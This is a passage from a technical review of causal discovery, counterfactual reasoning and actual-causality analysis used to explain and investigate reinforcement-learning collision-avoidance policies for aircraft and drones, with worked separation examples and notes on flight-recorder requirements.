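In *A comprehensive study on causal discovery between degradation paths*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared six methods, including a more stable version of PC, on NASA's C-MAPSS data from simulated turbofan engines. They used readings from 14 sensors over the last 40 cycles of 100 engines. All the readings drift as an engine wears out, which makes almost all of them look related, so they analysed the change from one cycle to the next. PC found 18 links, and GES found 12 of them. The other four methods gave no useful result.

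Neither PC nor GES determined the direction of any link. Of the 18 links, Chen and colleagues judged nine to be known from engineering, seven possible and two wrong. Both wrong links connect the pressure behind the compressor to the speed of the fan. PC and GES each found both, so agreement between the methods is only weak evidence that a link is real. Wear in the fan and compressor affects many of the sensors but was not recorded, and a hidden common cause of this kind may explain the wrong links.

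*Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) ran causal discovery 200 times on random subsets of the C-MAPSS engines. Repeating the analysis shows whether a link is stable, but it doesn't rule out a hidden common cause, which would produce the same false link every time. Experts still had to help decide the direction of causation.

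Results on real machines are less tidy. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) compares graphs that people supplied with graphs that software discovered in vehicle and robot logs. For one road vehicle's drive, the supplied graph had arrows from vehicle speed to all four wheel speeds. The discovered graph instead had an arrow from pitch rate to front right wheel speed.

The recording interval also affects the results of causal discovery. *TraffiDent* (2024) applied one constraint-based and one score-based method to road traffic and obtained similar graphs with different time lags. This result depended heavily on how often the sensors reported. If radar updates every six seconds, a crew that responds in four seconds would appear to respond instantly.

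Success on simulated data may not carry over to real data. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested tuned causal discovery methods on real financial records, where they did no better than simple pairwise correlations. In that dataset, 40 of 71 kinds of action were too rare to reveal an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Avoidance turns in severe encounters are also rare, so a team should count them before running any causal discovery software.

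Little published work seems to apply causal discovery to recordings of aircraft or drones in flight. The closest examples study flight delays. *Causal Discovery of Flight Service Process Based on Event Sequence* (2021) used the PC algorithm on ground-service logs from Xining Airport in China and concluded that speeding up four of the steps would not reduce delays. *A Spatio-Temporal Approach with Self-Corrective Causal Inference for Flight Delay Prediction* (2024) linked airports with Granger tests, which check whether past delays at one airport help to predict delays at another. A storm that reached one airport and then the other could produce the same result without delays at the first causing delays at the second.

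### Good control hides its own effects

Flight recordings also have a problem that more data cannot fix. PC and similar methods assume *faithfulness*, meaning that a cause and its effect will be correlated unless the graph implies otherwise. Kennaway shows that feedback controllers routinely break this assumption.

His simplest controller keeps a quantity P at zero against a disturbance D by adjusting its output O:

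dO/dt = −k·P

P = O + D.

In an autopilot, P could be the deviation from the chosen altitude, D the effect of gusts and O the effect of the elevator. The elevator's effect directly changes the deviation, but in a 1,000-second simulation their correlation was 0.002. The correlation between the elevator's effect and the gusts' effect was −0.999, although the controller never measures the gusts and reacts only to the deviation. Causal discovery software would therefore connect the elevator to the gusts and leave the altitude out.

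A good collision-avoidance policy does the same. With an offset of 2 NM, the policy from the earlier examples turns 10° at a gap of 40 NM and 5° at 80 NM, and the aircraft pass 5.5 NM apart both times. In a log of such flights, the gap and the turn vary but the miss distance doesn't, so neither the gap nor the turn appears to affect separation, and the better the policy is, the harder it is to learn from its log why it works.

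Engineers can avoid this by choosing turns at random in a simulator, so that the turn no longer depends on the gap. Causal discovery may then help check a graph drawn from physics, for instance by finding a relationship that the equations don't explain.

### Learned world models

Instead of writing equations, engineers can train a network, called a *world model*, to predict the next state from the current state and action. It predicts an average over whatever it cannot observe, which is often good enough for choosing an action but not for explaining a particular flight.

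*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a boat in an unknown current. Once the boat has moved, its position reveals something about the current. An ordinary world model ignores this when someone asks about a different heading and gives the average again. The paper proves that a model trained only on what happened cannot answer such questions on its own. Its remedy is to add an assumption, that changing the action changes the outcome by the same amount whatever the current was. The prediction for another action a′ is then

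observed outcome + [μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a)],

where μ is the world model's prediction and a is the action taken.

This assumption can fail in flight. In the earlier encounter, the crew began a 10° turn 18 seconds late and passed the intruder at 5.1 NM instead of 5.5. The formula also subtracts the missing 0.4 NM from the prediction for holding, giving 1.6 NM. That would be about right if wind had caused the shortfall. But the crew was slow to respond to an instruction, and holding involves no instruction, so it would still have given 2.0 NM. The equations above therefore have separate terms for the crew's delay and the wind, which the first version of the model combined in a single U.

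*Look Back* instead trains a network to edit the recorded outcome rather than generate a new one. The network does not have to learn how likely each disturbance is, which can make its task easier when the surroundings are complicated and the actions are few. *WhatIf* (2026) combines counterfactual prediction with an explicit causal graph for robots that handle objects. Both approaches still depend on keeping the hidden conditions the same when the action changes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that without a sound estimate of those conditions, the output is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

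Estimating a hidden condition usually requires knowing its true value at some stage. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes an algorithm that infers a hidden yes-or-no factor from the episode so far. The algorithm trains its inference component by comparing its guesses with the true value. A simulator can supply that value, but a flight recorder may not record it.

| Source of the model | What it assumes about hidden common causes |
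|---|---|
| Graph written by experts | The experts thought of every important one, and drew those they could not measure |
| PC or GES | There are none among the recorded variables |
| World model trained on logs | None affected both the recorded action and its outcome |
| World model trained on random actions | None affected the action, since chance decided it |
| Counterfactual world model | As for the world model it builds on; the hidden conditions also stay the same when the action changes |

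Some versions of PC can flag links that a hidden cause might explain, but they leave the direction of even more arrows undecided. For an encounter between two aircraft, physics and the system's design supply most of the graph, so it makes sense to build the graph from those first and use a learned model only for the parts that are hard to write down, such as how crews respond.

### Causal reinforcement learning on drones

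Researchers have tested very little causal RL in real flight, and some work described as causal contains no causal model. *Robust Policy Learning for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance with Causal Feature Selection* (Zhuang, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained simulated drones to avoid each other using depth images. An added filter switched off features of the image, and by the end of training it had removed about 58% of them. In a simulated forest the drones had not seen, the success rate rose from 69.1% to 86.8%.

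This is a large improvement, but the filter learned from the same reward as the policy, without a graph showing which features were causes, so it kept whatever was useful in training. The published comparison is with a policy that had no filter, so removing half the features by some other method might have worked as well. *Collision Avoidance for Multiple UAVs in Unknown Scenarios with Causal Representation Disentanglement* (Zhuang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) pursues the same goal by separating causal from non-causal factors before the policy learns, and again reports better results in unfamiliar scenes.

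Alwalan and Arana-Catania (2024), in *Wind Estimation in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Causal Machine Learning*, come closer to modelling a cause. They simulated a drone with explicit equations for thrust, drag and gravity, then used only its path to distinguish constant wind, turbulence and wind that changes with height. Their software searches for the thrust commands that best separate the paths into groups. Climbing, for instance, reveals more than level flight does about whether the wind changes with height. Only the wind could separate the paths in the simulation, but on a real drone a shifted load might also do so, and the search would reward that separation too.

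*RAPTOR* (2025) starts from a graph of a quadrotor's dynamics in which unmeasured properties of the aircraft affect every time step. Earlier readings and commands carry information about these properties, so the graph implies that the policy needs memory. The resulting policy flew real quadrotors that it had not encountered in training. These flights are good evidence that the policy works but only indirect evidence that the graph is correct, because a policy with memory might fly well even if some of the graph's arrows were wrong.

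## Answering "why", "why not" and "what if" from a causal model

Once engineers have equations for an encounter, they can calculate what would have happened on a particular flight if the aircraft had acted differently. They can use the result to tell a controller why a left turn would have been worse, but not to explain why the policy chose a right turn, because the equations describe the traffic and not the network. Published methods for answering such questions differ most in whether they run the trained policy.

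### A counterfactual in three steps

Suppose the policy turned the own aircraft 10° right in the opposite-heading encounter, and the two aircraft passed 5.1 NM apart where the model gives 5.5 NM. The simplest assumption is that everything the geometry leaves out adds a fixed amount U to the miss distance:

D = |2·cos(θ/2) + 40·sin(θ/2)| + U.

The calculation has three steps, which textbooks call abduction, action and prediction:

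1. Work out the disturbance from what happened: U = 5.1 − 5.5 = −0.4 NM.
2. Replace the policy's turn with the alternative, here do(θ = 0°).
3. Recalculate with the same disturbance. Holding would have given 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 NM.

Skipping the first step would give 2.0 NM, a prediction for a flight without any disturbance.

Answering "Why not left?" takes the same steps with do(θ = −10°). The geometry gives 1.5 NM, so the aircraft would have passed 1.1 NM apart. A left turn of about 21° would have been needed to keep 5 NM, whereas a right turn of just under 10° was enough. A controller can use that answer because it compares two instructions that someone could have given.

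It is hard to defend the assumption that U would have stayed at −0.4 NM whatever the aircraft did. The previous section showed that the answer for holding changes if the crew was slow, and the answer for turning left also depends on the cause. If a difference in wind pushed the intruder 0.4 NM to the right, then after a left turn the intruder would have passed on the right, and the wind would have carried it further away.

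| Cause of the missing 0.4 NM | Hold | 10° left |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed disturbance, cause unknown | 1.6 NM | 1.1 NM |
| Crew began the turn 18 seconds late | 2.0 NM | 1.1 NM |
| Wind pushed the intruder to the right | 1.6 NM | 1.9 NM |

The fixed disturbance matches the wind result for holding and the slow-crew result for turning left, but it doesn't match either cause for both actions. Every figure in the table is still far below 5 NM, so an analyst who doesn't know the cause can safely say that the right turn prevented a loss of separation, and should give the distance for a left turn as between 1.1 and 1.9 NM.

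Nobody knows the disturbance U before a flight, so the answer to a "what if" question should be a probability. If U varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.4 NM, a 10° right turn keeps 5 NM of separation about 88% of the time, and a 15° turn almost always does. Saulières describes work by Cruz and colleagues that estimates each action's probability of success. One version learns a table of these probabilities alongside the Q-values. An 88% chance of success is easier to understand than a Q-value of −9.

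### What would have made it turn left?

"What would have happened if it had turned left?" is about the aircraft. "What would have made it turn left?" is about the network, and an engineer can answer it by changing inputs until the output changes. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change:

minimise Σ |s′ᵢ − sᵢ| / σᵢ, such that π(s′) is a left turn and s′ could occur in flight.

Here s is the recorded input, s′ is the altered one, and σᵢ is the normal spread of input i in the traffic. Dividing by σᵢ makes inputs measured in miles comparable with inputs measured in knots.

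A simple search works like this:

1. List the inputs that may change, with limits for each.
2. Move one input at a time in small steps, recalculate whatever depends on it, and run the policy at each step. Moving the intruder's track from 2 NM left to 2 NM right, for instance, changes its bearing from about 3° left to 3° right but leaves its distance the same.
3. When the action changes, use smaller steps to find the boundary.
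4. If no single input changes the action, try pairs, then larger combinations.
5. Discard any state that no aircraft could reach, and report the smallest change that remains.

For a policy that turns away from the intruder's track, the search should stop soon after the track crosses to the right, a change of just over 2 NM. For the faulty policy that always turns right, the search finds nothing within the range and combinations the engineer searched.

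There are often several good answers. The policy might also have turned left if the next point on its route had been further left, or if a third aircraft had been on the right. All of these can be true of the same network, and which change counts as smallest depends on the choice of σ. Suppose the policy would have turned left if the intruder's track had moved by 2.1 NM, or if the route point had moved by 12°. With spreads of 3 NM and 20°, the scores are 0.7 and 0.6, so moving the route point is the smaller change. In a sector where tracks have a spread of 4 NM, the intruder's score falls to 0.53 and moving its track becomes the smaller change, although the policy and the encounter are the same. It seems best to show two or three answers that involve different inputs, and to state the scale.

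A search may also return tiny changes to many inputs at once. These can flip a network's decision, as the attack on Wang and colleagues' free-flight policy suggests. They are useless to a controller as explanations, but an engineer should keep them because radar noise could produce similar changes.

### Following an action to its goal

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) answer "why" questions by tracing a chain from an action to a reward. Their *action influence model* is an SCM in which each arrow is also labelled with an action, so a variable has one equation for every action that affects it. They developed it on a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. This version has four actions and nine variables.

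Researchers draw the graph by hand. While the agent trains, software fits the equations by regression, updating only those that belong to the action just taken. To answer "why this action?", the software follows the arrows from the first variable the action changes to the rewards at the end. It reports only the immediate effect and the goal.

The software answers "why not B?" by also tracing the chain for B and reporting only the values that differ. Take the question of why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks. The agent had one depot and the model's comparison case had three, so the software answers that the agent built the depot to increase that number, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

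In the two-aircraft encounter, the chain would run from the right turn to the miss distance and then to the penalty for losing separation. The answer would be "to increase the miss distance, because the goal is to stay 5 NM apart". This describes the traffic correctly, but the software produces it without running the policy, so it would give the same explanation for the faulty policy, which ignores where the intruder's track lies.

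Madumal and colleagues tested whether the model could predict an agent's next action. They assumed that the agent would choose the action associated with the largest gap between a variable's current value and the model's prediction. With linear regression, the predicted action was correct 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, 68.4% in Lunar Lander and 56.9% in a walking task. The walking task has continuous actions, which the method cannot handle accurately. The method should therefore be better suited to heading instructions from a short list than to a pilot's continuous stick movements. The high score in StarCraft II shows only that the agent usually acts as a sensible player would.

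Madumal and colleagues ran one of the more careful participant studies in this field. They divided 120 online participants equally among four kinds of explanation and showed them clips of the game. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know", for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Short causal chain | 10.90 |
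| Causal chain with detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. People shown the short causal chain did significantly better than those in the two non-causal conditions, but people shown the detailed version did not, so showing controllers the whole graph may not help them. Differences in trust were not significant.

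*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a later system that removes some of the restrictions by learning the graph from data and handling continuous actions, although somebody still has to supply the variables.

### Explaining an action by what comes next

A causal chain from action to goal leaves out what the agent will do in between. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports an experiment in which 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's play. Most of the explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form on a road, and the ice later causes somebody to slip.

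The experiment may exaggerate how much people think this way. Participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, so they were already thinking about the future.

The resulting system predicts the later action with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. A decision tree represents the policy, and an action influence model supplies the goal. The researchers tested the system with 90 participants in three StarCraft II scenarios: fighting, search and rescue, and building alongside a human. Its explanations led to better outcomes than two other kinds of explanation.

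A controller sees a blank display when the policy is waiting until the next radar update to turn. A prediction of the policy's next action could fill it. From "Holding now; 10° right in six seconds", the controller would know that a turn is planned, and one who doesn't want to wait could give it immediately. This doesn't require a recurrent network, because running the policy forward in a simulator gives its next action directly. The prediction can still be wrong if the traffic moves unexpectedly in those six seconds.

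### Finding causes inside the policy's own calculation

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) builds the SCM from the decision process instead of the flight. In the simplest version, the variables are the policy's inputs, the state they make up, and the action the policy takes in that state. An engineer can then ask which inputs caused the policy to turn right instead of left.

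Changing one input at a time fails to identify redundant causes. Suppose two intruders approach on the left and either alone would make the policy turn right. Removing only one doesn't change the turn, so the test identifies neither as a cause.

Nashed and colleagues use a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that allows the engineer to change other inputs first. An input is a *weak cause* of the turn if there is some set of changes to other inputs after which

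- the turn still happens when the input has its real value, even if the engineer makes only some of those changes
- the turn no longer happens when the input has a different value.

In the example, the engineer removes the second intruder and the policy still turns. Removing the first as well stops the turn, so the first intruder is a cause. The second is also a cause by the same reasoning.

Hana Chockler and Halpern's notion of *responsibility* then ranks the causes:

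responsibility = 1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other inputs that have to change first. Each of the two intruders scores ½. If the policy had needed both intruders to make it turn, removing either would have stopped it, and each would score 1. Shapley values with an empty sky as the baseline would give each intruder half the credit in both situations, so they could not tell an engineer whether one intruder would have been enough.

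This method would expose the faulty policy because it runs the policy for every combination. Changing the intruder's side, alone or with other inputs, would never produce a left turn, so the side cannot be a cause of turning right instead of left.

An exact search for causes can take a lot of computing time. With 20 inputs and nine alternative values for each, there are 180 ways to change one input, 15,390 ways to change two and 831,060 ways to change three. At 500 runs a second, the rate at which the *MonoRace* network runs on its drone, testing every pair would take half a minute and every set of three nearly half an hour. Computers on the ground are much faster, but testing every combination would take 10²⁰ runs. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents MeanRESP, an algorithm that ranks causes by responsibility and can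 approximate the exact search by sampling, and analyses how large the sampling errors are. Taking more samples makes the results more accurate but takes longer, so an investigator with a week available can get a more accurate explanation than a controller's display can provide quickly.

The framework can also look for causes among rewards, state-transition probabilities, and the values of future states. These are available in software that plans with an explicit model, but a trained network does not represent them explicitly, as Nashed and colleagues point out. An engineer with a PPO policy can therefore use the version that looks for causes among inputs, but would have to build the rest.

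In the 2023 study, 189 participants watched a simulated car and ranked explanations of its actions. The explanations all used the same sentence template, but their causes came from either Nashed and colleagues' method or one of three older methods that don't use causal analysis. Participants preferred the causal version for all three types of explanation that had an older method for comparison.

In the full ranking, causal explanations that referred to inputs or to future states tied for first. The older method based on inputs came next, ahead of the causal explanations based on rewards and on transition probabilities. People seem to care what an explanation is about at least as much as whether a formal causal analysis produced it. Participants only ranked the sentences, so their preferences don't show that they understood the car better.

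### Simulating the alternatives

Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a fixed SCM becomes unwieldy when many vehicles react to each other. Their method, CEMA, needs only a simulator that can generate likely futures:

1. Rewind the recording to a moment before the action in question.
2. Simulate many futures from there.
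3. Mark the futures in which the vehicle takes the same action again.
4. To find the goal, compare the average of each part of the reward, such as travel time, between the marked and unmarked futures.
5. To find outside causes, fit a simple classifier that predicts the action from what the other vehicles did, and rank their behaviour by its importance.

In one scenario, a self-driving car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in ahead of it and slows down. CEMA explains that the car did so to reach its goal sooner. If the passenger asks why changing lanes was faster, CEMA answers that the other vehicle is slower and still decelerating. CEMA's design follows a theory by Quillien and Lucas that people judge causes by imagining similar situations and noticing what tends to accompany the outcome.

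In simulated driving, CEMA picked causes that agreed with experts' explanations, even with many vehicles present. Participants rated its explanations on average at least as highly as those written by other people, and they trusted self-driving cars more after reading them. Human explanations are a high standard for fluency and relevance, but matching them is weaker evidence about what drove the decision, because a human observer can't see inside the car's software either.

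CEMA could expose the faulty policy if the simulated futures came from running that policy. The aircraft would turn right whichever side the intruder's track was on, so the side would have no influence in the classifier. But the futures also have to include intruders on the right, and airliners seldom shift their tracks by 4 NM within a minute, so an engineer would have to add those cases.

The comparison of average rewards, however, can be confounded in the same way as a flight log. If the policy turns only in the closer encounters, the marked futures may have smaller miss distances on average, making it look as if the aircraft turned in order to pass closer. The remedy is again to simulate both actions in every future.

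### Learning the links from the policy's behaviour

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), the most recent general method, builds its causal graph from a log of the trained policy running. Experts choose features that people can understand, and software tests every ordered pair. For features A and B, it learns to predict how much B will change next, given A and all the other features. It then estimates how that change would differ if A were one unit higher. If at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign, the software draws an arrow from A to B.

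Bayesian additive regression trees make the predictions by adding up the outputs of many small trees, and they also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. They produce a *global* graph of the whole log. They also produce a *local* graph for one moment, with a number on each arrow. In MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, a local graph showed that more barracks would lead to more long-range units, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units. A few steps later, a long-range unit from the new barracks destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

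Building the global graph took half a second with 14 features, compared with about 21 seconds for the PC algorithm described in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues also used the local graphs to predict the policy's actions:

| Task | Decision tree | Local causal graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Two-player Pong | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| Small version of MicroRTS | 80.3% | 86.0% |

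The graphs did better than the tree on all but the easiest task. The test covered only states in which the graph showed some cause for the action, so the scores don't apply to decisions that the method leaves unexplained.

Eight experienced players then predicted what would happen next in MicroRTS. All eight answers were correct with local graphs, compared with four out of eight without them. If each person answered one question in each condition, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The conditions also differed in other ways, since players could look back at earlier states and see SHAP scores without the graph but could not look back with it. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. One player at first thought two arrows in opposite directions contradicted each other, but they represented a trade-off between two kinds of unit.

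Zhang and colleagues state that the graph is a surrogate for the policy's behaviour and does not recover its internal reasoning. They also assume that the chosen features include every relevant common cause. A graph built from flight logs would have the problem described in the previous section, that good control hides its own effects.

### Tests on aircraft and drones

None of the participant studies above used an aircraft. Among these methods, the clearest results on flight come from the concept network that Rountree and colleagues tested on a simulated chase aircraft.

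Training adds three requirements. Switching on a concept that doesn't apply should leave the command unchanged. The concepts that do apply should be enough to produce the command, and the concepts' contributions should add up to the total. In moments labelled "lead pursuit" and "climb", on average 62.8% of the measured effect on the command passed through lead pursuit and 32.0% through climb.

Both figures behind the reason "mostly lead pursuit, and partly climb" have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points across ten training runs, so individual networks must have differed widely even though they were about equally accurate. Because the reason may differ between networks, an engineer has to repeat the measurement after every retraining. Most of the improvement over the older design came from the network's structure, which reached 88.1% for the applicable concepts without the three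 requirements and 94.5% with them. A pilot might accept a reason in this form, but Rountree and colleagues measured effects on commands and did not test whether pilots found the concepts helpful.

*Towards Probabilistic Causal Discovery, Inference & Explanations for Autonomous Drones* (2023) sets out a plan for using drones to survey salt mines. After losing its radio link, the drone has to return to a chosen area, find a safe landing place and land. The drone starts with a causal model that experts wrote. Wind in a mine can change suddenly, and nobody can predict exactly how salt dust will affect motors and sensors, so the plan is to update the model in flight. An explanation would have to use the model as it stood when the drone made its decision, so the drone must record each version.

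Kar, Banavar and colleagues (2024) compare explainability methods for a drone in *Comparison of Explainability Approaches for Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Flight Maneuvers*. Their key words include a causal model and a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values.

At least one user study has tested explanations with drones, though the explanations did not come from an SCM. In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) found that explanations given after a decision did little to teach people which drone was better for a mission. They concluded that explanations would probably help more before the decision. A "why not left?" answer given after the turn may therefore satisfy the controller without improving the next decision.

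### When the policy itself acts at random

A policy trained with PPO usually outputs probabilities, and the software randomly draws an action from them. If the policy gave 70% to a right turn and 30% to a left turn, and the software drew the right turn, then chance is part of the answer to "why not left?"

Counterfactuals become harder too. Imagine that moving the intruder would have cut the probability of a right turn to 40%. Would the policy still have turned right on this occasion? It depends on how the software uses its random number, which lies between 0 and 1:

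- If the software always assigns the lowest numbers to the right turn, the original draw was below 0.7. The policy would still turn right if the draw was below 0.4, so the chance is 4/7, or 57%.
- If the software assigns the lowest numbers to whichever action is more likely, the left turn takes everything below 0.6 after the change. Only draws between 0.6 and 0.7 would still produce a right turn, so the chance is 1/7, or 14%.

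Both programs have identical probabilities, so no amount of testing the network could distinguish them. A team can remove the problem by recording the random number with each decision, or by having the program always take the most likely action in operation.

### Putting the answer into words

Every method above produces variables and numbers that someone has to turn into a sentence. Madumal and colleagues and Nashed and colleagues used templates with gaps for the action and its causes. Templates sound stiff, but they can't introduce a reason that did not come from the causal model. A language model writes more naturally and can answer follow-up questions, but it may introduce new reasons in doing so.

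Suppose the causal model supplies three results: right 5.1 NM, hold 1.6 NM, left 1.1 NM. Asked to explain the turn, a language model might write:

> The aircraft turned right, as the rules of the air require for head-on traffic, because a left turn would have reduced separation to 1.1 NM.

The rules of the air do require aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, so a controller would find this explanation convincing. But the rule isn't in the causal model. If it isn't in the policy's reward either, the explanation attributes to the policy a principle it never learned, and the controller might then rely on the policy to follow other rules. Even the word "because" is unjustified, since the three distances show that the right turn was better, but not that the network compared them.

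Giving the language model a record of the policy's behaviour does not solve this. The research page *XAI* summarises a study that tested whether language models could work out how RL agents behave from the agents' past states and actions. The models offered some insight but did not fully model the agents.

It is safer to take the content of the explanation from the causal model and use the language model only to phrase it. Software can then split the finished text into claims, each with a variable, a value and a direction, and check that every claim appears in the causal model's output. In the example, this check would accept the 1.1 NM figure and reject the rule. The software also has to check causal words, because "turned right and passed at 5.1 NM" and "turned right in order to pass at 5.1 NM" contain the same number, but only the second gives a reason for the turn.

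A template is enough for a controller who has two seconds to read a message. An engineer or investigator has time for longer answers and follow-up questions, and can read the causal model's raw output next to the text.

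## Finding the cause of a failure after the flight

After a loss of separation, an investigator has to find out what caused that event, rather than what usually causes such events. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes *actual causality*, which concerns particular events, from *type causality*, which covers general statements such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

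An investigator can answer only the general question from the log of 1,000 encounters used earlier. Controllers held the heading in 20 severe encounters, and ten of those ended in a loss of separation. Turning had a loss rate of 10% in severe encounters, so if there is no hidden confounder, about two of the 20 aircraft would still have lost separation had they all turned. Both, one or neither of those two could be among the ten that actually lost it, so turning would have saved at least about eight of the ten and perhaps all of them. Even with no hidden confounder, the log is not enough to tell whether turning would have saved a particular flight.

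### Two faults, each enough on its own

Suppose the policy sends its turn commands directly to the own aircraft's autopilot. The intruder's track has moved from 8 NM to 2 NM on the left, but the radar feed has frozen and the policy still receives 8 NM. It commands no turn, which would be correct for an 8 NM offset. The autopilot is also off, and the pilot is flying straight ahead by hand, so the aircraft would not have turned even if the policy had commanded it. The two aircraft pass 2.0 NM apart.

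Lawyers use the "but for" test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Here the investigator corrects each fault in turn and recalculates:

| Radar track | Autopilot | What happens | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | Off | No command, no turn | 2.0 NM |
| Correct | Off | Policy commands 10° right, nobody flies it | 2.0 NM |
| Stale | On | Autopilot holds the heading | 2.0 NM |
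| Correct | On | Aircraft turns 10° right | 5.5 NM |

Correcting either fault alone would not have prevented the loss of separation, so by this test neither fault caused it. The teams responsible for the radar feed and the autopilot could each show that their own fault made no difference. Halpern gives an example with the same structure, in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough to start a forest fire.

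### How Halpern and Pearl's definitions treat the two faults

Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) notes that Halpern alone proposed the third version. All three versions require that the cause and the effect both happened and that the cause includes nothing unnecessary. A broken cabin light, for instance, cannot be part of the cause if the remaining factors meet the definition's other conditions without it.

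The 2001 version lets the investigator suppose that other things had been different before applying the "but for" test. If the autopilot had been on, a correct track would have given 5.5 NM and a stale one 2.0 NM, so the stale track is a cause. If the track had been correct, the result would have depended on whether the autopilot was on, so the autopilot being off is also a cause. Nashed and colleagues used the same idea to find redundant causes among a policy's inputs.

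This freedom can make a harmless fault count as a cause. Suppose the main feed froze but a working backup gave the policy the correct position, so the policy commanded the turn, and separation was lost only because the autopilot was off. The 2001 version still counts the frozen feed as a cause, because the investigator may imagine both a failed backup and a working autopilot. The 2005 version prevents this by requiring the effect to occur even if the investigator makes only some of the imagined changes. With the autopilot on and the backup working as it really did, the frozen feed does not lead to a loss of separation, so it is not a cause. In the original two-fault case, each fault is a cause under both versions.

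Halpern's modified version is stricter because the investigator may hold other variables only at their actual values. The investigator therefore cannot assume the autopilot was on when testing the track, and neither fault passes the test on its own. Correcting both prevents the loss, so the two faults together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

The modified version seems more useful for safety recommendations because it distinguishes losses that either of two faults was enough to cause from losses that needed both. If the loss had needed both faults, each would pass the "but for" test and count as a cause by itself, and correcting either would have prevented the loss. When either fault is enough, the pair is the cause, and preventing the loss requires correcting both. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his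 is useful.

The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. Suppose the investigator adds a variable for "the aircraft ignored a turn command", so that a loss occurs if the track is stale or the aircraft ignores a command. There was no turn command on this flight, so the new variable is false. The modified definition lets the investigator hold it at false while correcting the track, and the loss then does not occur. The stale track is now a cause on its own, and the autopilot is no longer part of the cause.

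Halpern gets the same reversal by adding a variable to the forest fire example. He considers this a strength, since including the variable means the investigator cares how the event came about. In an accident report it is also a risk. The test relies on a flight where the policy commanded a turn, the autopilot was off and the aircraft somehow responded to the command. An autopilot manufacturer would have good reason to prefer that model. Investigators should therefore publish their equations and report whether a reasonable change to them alters the result.

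### What the recorder has to keep

Investigators need a proper recording of the flight to run these tests. Under EXP-09 in Issue 2, EASA expects the applicant to provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA intends the data to help operators check that they are using the system safely, applicants look for problems such as inputs drifting away from what the design assumed, and safety investigators reconstruct accidents and serious incidents.

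For investigations, EASA suggests recording enough to

- reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs in order
- identify when communication or cooperation between the system and its user deteriorated, which may take voice recordings or images of the user's workstation
- identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the event.

Recording should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. An airborne system needs crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power. Investigators also need the tools and documentation to convert the data into human-readable form.

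On the two-fault flight, a log of the policy's inputs and outputs would look normal, because the policy received an offset of 8 NM and held. To discover the stale track, the investigator needs the time of each radar reading and the intruder's true position, perhaps from the intruder's own recorder. Under EXP-08 the log would also include the results of the system's self-monitoring, such as whether its inputs were within the expected range, but 8 NM is an ordinary offset and would pass that check. The autopilot's state is neither an input nor an output of this policy, so it has to come from the aircraft's flight data recorder.

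EASA's suggestions for EXP-09 do not mention the policy's version or its random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws. An investigator needs both to replay a decision. If engineers have retrained the network since the flight, the current version may turn where the old one held course. A team can avoid this problem by archiving every version and logging the version's identifier with each flight.

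The seed matters when the policy outputs probabilities, because a replay with new random numbers may draw a different action. The right seed reproduces the decision only if the program makes the same draws in the same order, so it is safer to log each draw as well. A policy that keeps learning in flight, like the Citation controller described earlier, has no fixed version, so an investigator would need its weights at the time of the decision.

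### Replaying the flight

With those data, an investigator can work through the following steps:

1. Collect the policy's inputs, outputs, version and random draws together with the other recordings, and align their clocks.
2. Run the policy on the recorded inputs and check that it produces the recorded commands. If it doesn't, find out whether the version, the draws or the recording is wrong before going further.
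3. Reproduce the flight in a simulator, using the recordings to estimate the wind and the crew's delay. This is the first step of the three-step counterfactual calculation.
4. Correct one suspected fault, keep everything else from that flight, and run the policy and the aircraft together from that point.
5. If no single correction prevents the loss, try pairs and then larger combinations.
6. Report the smallest combinations that prevent it, with the assumptions behind them and the questions that remain open.

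Step 4 requires running the policy live in the simulator. The intruder's relative positions were recorded on a flight in which the aircraft didn't turn, so they are wrong once it turns in the simulator, and the policy has to receive the new position at every step.

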